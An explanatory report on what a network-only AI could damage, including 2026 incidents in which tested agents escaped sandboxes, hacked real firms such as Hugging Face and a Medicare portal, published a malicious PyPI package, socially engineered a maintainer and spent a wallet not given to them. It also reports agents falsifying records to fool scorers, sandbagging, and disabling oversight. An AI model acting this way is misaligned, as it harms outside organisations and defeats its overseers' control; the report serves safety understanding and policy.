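# What an AI with only network access could do to cause damage

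## What network access allows, and how damage is counted

AI models such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude run on chips in data centres and have no bodies. A *network-only AI* is an AI that can act only by sending and receiving data. It can still affect a great deal, because payments, hospital records, electricity distribution and most office work now pass through computers that accept instructions over a network. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades about how much damage such a system could do. For most of that time they had only thought experiments to go on, but in 2026 developers disclosed real cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems.

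### The basic actions

A language model on its own only produces text. Someone can turn it into an *agent*, an AI model set up to take many actions in sequence towards a goal, by connecting it to a program that treats part of that text as commands. The program carries out each command and returns the result as text, and the model then writes the next command. What the agent can do depends on which commands the program accepts and which other computers respond to them.

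The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives examples of what people authorise such systems to do: execute code, start financial transactions, open accounts online and communicate with other systems. Reading and writing data is a fifth basic action, and the systems can communicate with people too.

- It can read and write data, from web pages and emails to the records in a company's database.
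- It can run code, on the machine its operator provides or on any other machine that lets it in.
- It can hold accounts, which give it an identity that other services recognise and a set of things they will let it do.
- It can move money, if an account or a payment tool allows it.
- It can talk to people, by text, by voice, or through a service that passes messages on.

Most tasks combine several of these five, and an agent with none of them would be harmless but useless. Renting a server, for example, takes an account, then a payment, then code to run on the server. Companies are building standard channels for these combinations because they make agents useful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions Google's protocol for payments by agents and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside tools.

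None of the five moves a physical object. To do that, the data has to reach a machine connected to the network or a person who can act on it. Alan Turing remarked in a 1951 radio talk that a digital computer could replace any rival calculating machine but could not replace a bulldozer. To open a valve, an AI has to reach the computer that controls it or someone standing near it. An online order for chemicals goes through both a machine and a person, since software takes the order and a warehouse worker packs it. Physical harm over a network is therefore always limited by what the machine can do or what the person will do, since a pump runs no faster than its motor allows and the warehouse worker may ask what the order is for.

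### Three ways to harm a computer system

Computer security has standard terms for what can go wrong inside computer systems. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004), which US federal agencies use, defines three kinds of loss. Confidentiality is lost when information is disclosed without authorisation, integrity when information is modified or destroyed without authorisation, and availability when access to information or to a system is disrupted.

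NIST has each organisation grade each loss as low, moderate or high. A loss is low if the organisation can still perform its main functions, but noticeably less well. It is high if the organisation cannot perform one or more of those functions, or if people die or suffer life-threatening injuries. The document's worked examples show how much the grade depends on what the system is for.

| Information or system (examples from NIST) | Data exposed | Data altered | Service lost |
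|---|---|---|---|
| Public information on a web server | not applicable | moderate | moderate |
| Law-enforcement investigation files | high | moderate | moderate |
| Sensor readings at a power plant | not applicable | high | high |
| The plant's control system as a whole | moderate | high | high |

For the investigators, exposure is the worst outcome. A stranger reading the power plant's sensor data would do no harm, but changing the data could leave the operators relying on false numbers. The last row takes the highest grade of anything the system holds, except that the managers in the example raise exposure from low to moderate because a leak could also reveal how the control system works.

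### Four questions about any harm

A single grade helps an agency decide how well to protect a server, but it is less useful for comparing one route to harm with another, because it combines duration, money and injury and looks at one organisation at a time. Asking four questions keeps these separate: how many systems or people one action affects (its *reach*), how bad the harm is to each of them, how long it takes to restore normal service (the *recovery time*), and what nobody can restore.

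Suppose an agent gets into scheduling software that two hundred clinics share. If it scrambles the appointments, all two hundred clinics are in trouble by mid-morning, patients miss treatment, and technicians need four days to fully restore the schedule from backups. A patient whose illness got worse in those four days may not fully recover. If the agent instead copies the medical notes, it reaches just as many clinics, but none of them closes and there is hardly any recovery time to measure. However, no technician can make the notes secret again. Scrambling the schedule is worse if damage is measured by disruption, but stealing the notes is worse for most of the patients if it is measured by permanence.

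Reach depends heavily on how much organisations share. The clinics are all affected because they bought the same software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly argues that because applications in healthcare, finance and education rely on a small number of AI models, a single flaw can cause failures in several sectors at once.

### Capability, inclination and opportunity

Much public argument confuses whether an AI could do something harmful with whether it would. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes three conditions that must all hold before AI systems could escape human control: sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives them the opportunity. The same distinctions apply to smaller harms.

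Suppose a company installs the same model twice. The first copy answers customers' questions in a chat window. The second manages the company's cloud servers and has permission to start new machines and copy files between them. The copies are equally able to write a command that deletes a database, and equally inclined or disinclined to do so, but only the second has the opportunity to run it.

An AI's inclination to do harm can come from a person who tells it to, or from training, without anyone intending it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It could still navigate, but training had given it a slightly different goal from the one the researchers intended.

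Tests often measure one thing, such as capability, while seeming to measure another, such as inclination. When researchers gave models a goal and told them to achieve it "at all costs", some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. This is good evidence of capability but much weaker evidence of inclination, because the instruction supplied much of the motive. Tests can also make models look safer than they are. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would lead to restrictions, and models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. A poor score therefore does not prove that a model lacks an ability, and good behaviour in a test is only partial evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

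### What counts as loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term *loss of control* only for cases where nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". A criminal who directs an AI to shut down a hospital's computers may kill people, but this is not loss of control, because the criminal controls the AI throughout. An agent that breaks into a company's server on its own is a *rogue AI*, meaning one that acts outside the control of any person or organisation. If its developer switches it off the next morning, this is not loss of control either, because control was easy to regain. The definition also leaves out the slow case in which people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they no longer really make them.

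Other definitions set different thresholds. The previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), required that there be "no clear path to regaining control", which seems to exclude a disaster that people know how to end, but only at ruinous cost. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers the risk that people can no longer reliably steer, change or switch off a model. It doesn't mention cost, so an owner's losing control of a model for a single afternoon might qualify. Experts who give very different odds for loss of control may therefore be estimating the odds of different events.

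Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, argues that "extremely costly" cases need a plan for containing the AI and recovering afterwards, while the only useful work on "impossible" cases is to change the conditions that would create them before they occur. "Impossible" means that people are stuck with whatever situation results, which need not be extinction. The most drastic containment measures in this scheme include shutting down power infrastructure, on which life-support equipment depends, so a full count of the damage has to include the harm people cause in trying to stop the AI.

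### Pulling the plug and finding hands

People held two intuitions about network-only AI long before there was any AI that could test them. One is that whoever controls the electricity can stop a machine that has no body, and the other is that a clever enough machine with a network connection would soon find ways to act physically.

Turing raised the first in the same 1951 talk. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes the passage, in which he imagines people keeping thinking machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". He added that even so, the species should feel greatly humbled. Some later writers held that an AI has no reason to resist being switched off unless someone programs it to value its own survival. But the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to resist,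 because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*, makes the same point with the example of a machine that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built a small mathematical model of this disagreement. A robot is considering an action that is worth some amount *U* to a human, but it doesn't know whether *U* is positive or negative. The robot can act at once, bypassing the off switch, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or announce its plan and leave the human free to press the switch. If the human always judges correctly, the action goes ahead only when *U* is positive, so announcing the plan keeps every good outcome and replaces every bad one with 0.

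In an invented example, the robot's action is worth +4 with probability 0.7 and −6 with probability 0.3. Acting at once yields 2.8 − 1.8 = 1.0 on average. Waiting for the human yields 2.8 if the human always judges correctly, so the robot does better by 1.8 if it leaves the switch alone. If the human judges wrongly four times in ten, waiting yields 0.6 × 2.8 − 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.96. That is slightly less than acting at once, so the robot has a reason to disable the switch. A robot that is certain its plan is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the human ever makes a mistake.

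So a machine might have good reason to let people switch it off, provided it is unsure what they want and trusts their judgement. But the model assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human. It also assumes that the robot can disable the switch, so the result is about whether the robot would choose to do so and doesn't show whether a real AI could keep itself running.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal argument for regulating AI, gives more practical reasons why an AI might be hard to shut down. It might be so decentralised that it has no central switch, be so deeply embedded in power grids or finance that shutting it down would wreck what depends on it, or hide until it is too late. Only the last of these requires an AI that is better at hiding than people are at finding it. Software already runs in many places, and some institutions already cannot work without it. The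 paper also accepts that people might succeed in disabling even a runaway superintelligence. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats an "Off Switch" for AI as something still to be designed. Its open research questions include who should hold the switch, how to keep an AI or a human hacker from getting at it, and how widely models could spread before no switch would work.

The best-known statement of the other intuition is in *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The book describes an AI that far exceeds human ability and starts out only as software. It could take over robotic equipment and automated laboratories by hacking, persuade people to do physical tasks for it, or earn money online and buy the services it needed. These are again the connected machine and the person, with payment as a second way of recruiting the person. Bostrom writes, "A superintelligence's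 power resides in its brain, not its hands", and adds that a single compliant human helper would probably be enough to get it through its preparations.

This argument concerns an extreme case. *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, points out that Bostrom calls an ability a "superpower" only when it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. The guide also quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubts that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Bostrom relies on the fact that a modest increase in brain size gave humans command of the planet. Davis answers that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. This is a fair objection to the idea that a superintelligence could do nearly anything. It is weaker against the narrower claim that an AI online could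 find somebody to run an errand for it, because that takes no unusual intelligence. Bostrom notes that every day people persuade gullible strangers on the internet to follow simple instructions.

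## What AI agents have done to outside systems so far

Most of the well-documented cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems without being asked began as tests of hacking skill. Developers run these tests before releasing a model to learn what a criminal could do with it. In a typical test, called a capture-the-flag exercise, the agent has to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden string of text, the flag. A model that refuses to hack would score badly however capable it is, so testers usually switch off the filters that block hacking requests from ordinary customers. This is called an *evaluation with reduced safeguards*. It is safe only if the agent cannot harm real systems, but in 2026 several organisations discovered that the agents they were testing could do so.

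### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent software with a particular *vulnerability*, a flaw that lets someone do what the owner did not allow, and asks the agent to use it to get the flag.

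The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). This is an outside review by staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models.

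OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. It had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and that about 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

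Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took full control of at least one. According to OpenAI's technical report, they also obtained credentials for Hugging Face's live systems, a limited amount of internal data and four private code repositories. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) had earlier disclosed that the agents also got into four accounts on four other services, two of which they only read. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

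Hugging Face's security team and its own AI agents detected the intrusion before OpenAI did, and stopped it. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, five days before OpenAI publicly named its models as the source. It had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI worked out what had happened.

OpenAI had missed several chances to step in. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents overloaded an internal software service until it failed. OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Its security systems raised the decisive alert only on 19 July, by which time agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The company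 had a system for monitoring what models write as they reason, but had not been running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the system's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

OpenAI says the agents carried out the break-in "for no improvement on evaluation score". Most of them already had the correct flags, which they had worked out by cheating, and OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had got its flag. But some had read the published paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would fail them unless they had used the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were mostly looking for clues to how the scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's first account, in July, had described the break-in as a hunt for the solutions.

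### Anthropic's three incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, about one in 23,500, a Claude model reached the internet and then got into a real organisation's systems. The six runs made up three incidents, the earliest in April, and none of the break-ins required advanced hacking. The models had been told they had no internet access, but they had no barrier to bypass because Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had misunderstood each other and left the connection open.

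In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that had the same name as a real website. In four runs, it attacked the real company instead, took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real but continued the attack. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents.

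In the second incident, which spread further, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which Python programmers download code. The package stayed up for about an hour before PyPI's own security systems removed it, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent that company's credentials back to Claude, which used them to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026.

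In the third, an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run, it concluded that the company was real and stopped on its own.

Anthropic found all three incidents within a day of starting to look, but it had missed the earliest for about three months. By 30 July it had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

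### The AI Security Institute's test

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which seven models attacked simulated networks over 122 runs. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' hacking filters. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

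Most of these came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent to get harmful code into an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. Deceiving a person to get into a system or get something done is called *social engineering*. Agents also sent files and messages to real people, and one left public offers of help for other agents working on the same challenge. Later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

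On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine and stopped every run within an hour. AISI has found no resulting harm in the outside world. It says that several cases came close to causing harm, and that human vigilance prevented it but might not be enough against a more capable agent.

AISI's rate of ten runs in 122, about 8%, is not directly comparable with Anthropic's one in 23,500. Anthropic counted only runs in which a model got into someone's systems, while AISI counted any action outside the limits of the test, including failed attempts. Nine of the ten runs were among the 43 by Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 by GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, since some agents built on what earlier ones had left. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or when the agents understood that they were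 dealing with real people.

### The Medicare portal and OpenAI's other cases

On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Its task was to research medical spending, and nobody had asked it to hack anything. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent turned to the portal, where it read parts of the internal program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or deleted anything.

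As far as the documents show, neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the break-in at the time. OpenAI's security team had recorded the case by 12 August, after a review covering billions of runs, but the company did not tell Services Australia until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. OpenAI emailed the warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff found it the next afternoon. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

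OpenAI now publishes such cases on a dedicated page. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, counted 19 there by mid-October, the earliest from January and most from May or June. Some did not involve outside systems. In one that OpenAI rated critical, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had at first blocked its request. In another, on 26 June, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September. In both cases, the agent considered in its written reasoning whether the action was ethical, then went ahead. The agent that used the wallet concluded that the money was "effectively abandoned".

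The published list is probably incomplete, because outsiders have found cases before OpenAI disclosed them. Researchers who call themselves the Nightingale collective documented more than 15,000 edits that OpenAI's agents had made since mid-May to DseWiki, a German-language site about coding. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company had known for weeks but had not disclosed the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared". The collective then found more websites where agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had acted without permission, as Fortune (2026) reported in September. OpenAI had handled the Hugging Face break-in as a security breach but the wiki edits as research on misbehaving models. It acknowledged that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting model misbehavior, according to SiliconANGLE.

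### The cases side by side

| Case | Setting | What the agents reached | Known harm | Who noticed | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models, Hugging Face | Hacking test, filters off, internet meant to be off | 41 servers, credentials, four code repositories | Loss of private code and some internal data | Hugging Face by 16 July, OpenAI on 19 July | Hugging Face's defenders, then OpenAI stopping the runs |
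| Claude Opus 4.7 | Hacking test, filters off, internet on by mistake | One company's credentials and database | Exposure of several hundred rows of data | Anthropic, in its July review | No intervention reported |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Same | 15 systems, then more of one security company's | Theft of that company's credentials | PyPI's security systems within about an hour, Anthropic in July | PyPI removing the package |
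| Anthropic research model | Same | One company's application | Unauthorised access | Anthropic, in its July review | The model stopping by itself |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI | Hacking test, filters off, internet on by design | Real people and an open-source project | None found | AISI, on 28 July | A maintainer's refusal, then AISI stopping the runs |
| OpenAI agent, Medicare portal | Research task, usual safeguards absent | Program files, settings and non-public data | No sign of access to patients' records | OpenAI by 12 August, the agency on 11 September | No intervention reported |
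| OpenAI model, cryptocurrency wallet | Test task | Somebody else's wallet | Unauthorised spending | OpenAI, in September | No intervention reported |

The outside organisations suffered mainly a loss of confidentiality, one of NIST's three kinds of loss. The only outage among these cases hit OpenAI's own software service, and no account mentions an injury or a business forced to stop operating. Hugging Face and AISI were watching for unusual activity and caught it within days. In the other cases, the developer found the intrusion weeks or months later by searching old records, then told the system's owner. An agent with worse intentions would have had those weeks or months to use what it had taken.

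### Faulty tests or misaligned models

*Misalignment* means that a model does things its developer did not authorise and would not have wanted. People disagree about whether these incidents show misaligned models or badly run tests, and the answer affects how much the incidents reveal about AI outside a laboratory.

Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models were told to capture a flag and wrongly told that they were offline, so they mistook real systems for simulated ones, "arguably reasonably". ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes later reports in which both companies put much of the blame on small mistakes that let the agents online, and on tasks that were too hard or impossible. AISI also found that a faulty prompt in some of its runs led the agent to conclude that it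 could not solve the task without going beyond its limits.

Impossible tasks clearly contributed to agents breaking the rules. According to OpenAI, 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the Hugging Face incident were among the 198 that no model had ever solved. But at AISI, some agents broke the rules even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. A false belief about being in a simulation can't be the whole explanation either, because only one of Anthropic's three models stopped when it learned the truth.

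The agents that attacked Hugging Face had instructions to use only the specified flaw in the specified program. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined it anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents in contact with one another during the attack took part. Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that breaking into an outside firm to pass the test was "definitely on the list of not okay" methods. Some agents declined, including one quoted by OpenAI that called the activity "clearly unethical".

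It is less clear how explicit the limits were in AISI's test. AISI says it did not specifically tell the agents to leave real people alone, because that had not seemed necessary with models trained to behave well. According to OpenAI's account of the same test, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and named several systems as off limits.

Training is a likely source of the inclination. Developers train agents by rewarding successful attempts, and an automated grader usually decides what counts as success. Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, argues that when the grader misses a cheat, it rewards the cheat anyway, so the model becomes more likely to cheat next time. OpenAI's investigation supports this. During a training run that contributed to the research model, attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common, and the training then reinforced them.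 The agent that kept returning to the coin's old position had learned a slightly wrong goal in much the same way.

An agent can do all of this without a hidden agenda. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, told Fortune (2026) the day after OpenAI's disclosure that the Hugging Face incident showed no sign of scheming, in which a model pretends to pursue one goal while pursuing another. The later review complicates this a little, because it found that agents put a lot of effort into falsifying records of their own actions. But wherever Wijk and colleagues could read the reasoning behind the falsification, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The Mythos 5 agent at AISI did try to fool people, though AISI thinks this too was a by-product of trying to finish the task.

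Most of the documented break-ins involved models running without some of the protections that customers' versions have, so the incidents are poor evidence of how often a public chatbot would break into something. When OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, the models' tendency to break into infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. Anthropic says that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models did. AISI sees no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

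They are more informative about what happens inside AI companies. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, points out that models run without guardrails there, and adds that AISI has found ways around GPT-5.6's guardrails anyway. Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some risk when a developer launches tens of thousands of agents at once. Agents also misbehave outside tests. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agent misconduct in general, includes 24 cases from public documents, and METR believes most of them happened in real use.

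Both explanations are needed, in proportions that vary by incident. Open connections, impossible tasks and missing monitoring gave the agents the opportunity, and training had made many of them inclined to finish the task by means they described as unauthorised in their own reasoning. Anthropic's third incident was mostly the result of a faulty test, since the model stopped once it understood where it was. The Hugging Face attack owed much more to misalignment. The Medicare case did not involve a hacking exercise, so the agent's behaviour there is hard to blame on one.

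Transformer goes further and calls the Hugging Face attack a textbook case of "misalignment and loss of control". The attack does not meet the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because OpenAI stopped the runs and locked the research model away within days of understanding what was happening. The agents were rogue for a while, and regaining control was difficult but far from impossible. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, agrees and thinks it "might be the last one we get".

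The outside review also has limits. Its three unpaid investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, but could not question the research model. Their remit did not cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. They had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and say they cannot rule out that it lied to them.

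### The official response

The companies acted before any regulator did. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models intended for release, and at the end of August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and now monitors all such runs for misaligned behaviour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false.

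In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example. The bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders and to report serious incidents, such as those that cause ten or more deaths or $100 million in damage. But as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains, the reporting duty covers only events outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The duty would therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face break-in. The draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

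After the Medicare case, Australia set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review by government agencies. The case also strengthened the government's argument for a dedicated AI safety law in 2027.

The European Union already had a law in force, the AI Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission's AI Office has had the power to enforce those rules since 2 August 2026. In October the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information. It had judged the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

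Testing complicates the AI Act, as it does the American bill, because the Act exempts research and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents that happened during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that Bloomberg's sources think the break-ins could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the two companies' replies.

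## How well AI can break into computer systems

Most of the break-ins of 2026 took little skill. Models from Google and Meta also got into real systems during tests that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in most of these cases the models used basic means, such as exposed login details. Tests on harder targets therefore give a better idea of how well AI can hack.

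### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually has four stages: the attacker finds a weakness, uses it to get in, widens that access, and then carries out the goal of the intrusion. Suppose a thief wants the unpublished designs of a small engineering firm. The thief finds a vulnerability in the software behind the firm's website and uses it to run commands on the web server. The designs are on another computer, so the thief has to move from machine to machine inside the firm's network, gaining the permissions of more senior staff along the way, before reaching the designs and copying them.

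An attacker can fail at any of these stages. Many flaws only crash a program, and it takes further work to turn one into an *exploit*, a working attack that makes the program do what the attacker wants. The exploit fails if the firm has already installed a *patch*, the software maker's correction. A *zero-day* is a flaw the maker does not know about, so there is no patch for it. The firm's security staff may also notice the attacker halfway through and cut off the connection. But a stolen password gets an attacker in without any exploit.

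Researchers have often tested how well AI can find flaws, write exploits and expand its access. They know much less about how well it can avoid detection, because in most tests nobody is watching for intruders.

### Finding flaws

The largest public record of AI finding flaws comes from Project Glasswing. In early April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix flaws in their own software. Anthropic did not release the model publicly because it had no safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the project had uncovered more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity by 22 May. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

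Anthropic also ran Mythos Preview on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model reported 6,202 flaws that it rated as serious. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, checked 1,752 of them and found that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were serious. In more than a quarter of the reports checked, the flaw was real but less serious than the model had rated it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), rejects the common belief that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He also finds it suspicious that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic would not release details. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. Anthropic answers that publishing details of unpatched flaws would help attackers, that the usual 90 days for fixing them had barely begun,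 and that some overloaded maintainers had asked it to report more slowly. The outside reviews make it unlikely that most of the flaws were imaginary. Schneier's doubt that Mythos is better than other models is harder to answer, because Anthropic did not run other models on the same code and Mozilla's two figures come from different versions of Firefox.

Other models besides Mythos can do this work. AISI had several models search its own computing platform for weaknesses. One found a way for an ordinary user to reach other people's data by chaining five steps. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it, and finding it cost less than £150.

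Irregular, which helped run Anthropic's hacking tests, has a set of 226 challenges based on current commercial software and devices, with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. It solved 39% of the challenges Irregular classes as hard, but none in the top category, "Elite".

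### Turning a flaw into an exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the test that OpenAI's agents were taking when they attacked Hugging Face, focuses on writing exploits. Its 898 tasks come from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and 193 in the core of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the software, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, so it doesn't have to find the flaw itself. It has two hours to take over the program and retrieve the flag. Other AI agents then check whether it used the intended flaw.

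Wang and colleagues first ran the tasks with the software's standard built-in defences off, then repeated the successful ones with the defences on.

| Model | Flags captured through any flaw | Through the intended flaw | Through the intended flaw, defences on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 226 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 210 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 15 | 0 |
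| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 11 | 4 | 0 |

Ordinary defences stopped about 70% of Mythos Preview's exploits and more than 80% of GPT-5.5's. But the best models were better at finding flaws than the test required. In 69 tasks, Mythos Preview got the flag through a flaw other than the intended one, usually one it found nearby.

Those results date from May 2026, when the best score was 17.5%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 42.4%, against 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI used its own set-up, so the May and September scores are only roughly comparable. Some of the tasks are impossible. If the creators are right that the share is 30% to 40%, Astra solved between 61% and 71% of the rest. OpenAI's records suggest the share is lower, since its models had solved all but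 198 (22%) of the tasks before the July incident, although some of the recorded solutions may have relied on a different flaw.

Testing models on old flaws is also risky, because a model may have read about them in training. On ExploitBench, a similar test, Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI then built a new version from 20 serious browser flaws first made public between June and August 2026, and the scores fell to 39.0% and 5.5%. The new flaws may have been harder, but the drop is large enough to suggest that memory had helped with the old ones. Astra still scored higher than the older model, and during the new test it found and used two zero-days.

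The evidence conflicts on how well AI can break into well-protected systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rates Astra "Critical" for hacking, the first of the company's models to get that rating. A model qualifies if it can write working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a broad goal. In tests led by experts, Astra broke through all the layers of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Irregular, however, saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". The two companies may mean different things by "hardened", and OpenAI's experts may have drawn out more of the model's ability than Irregular's standard challenges did. Neither company has published enough detail to show why their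 results differ.

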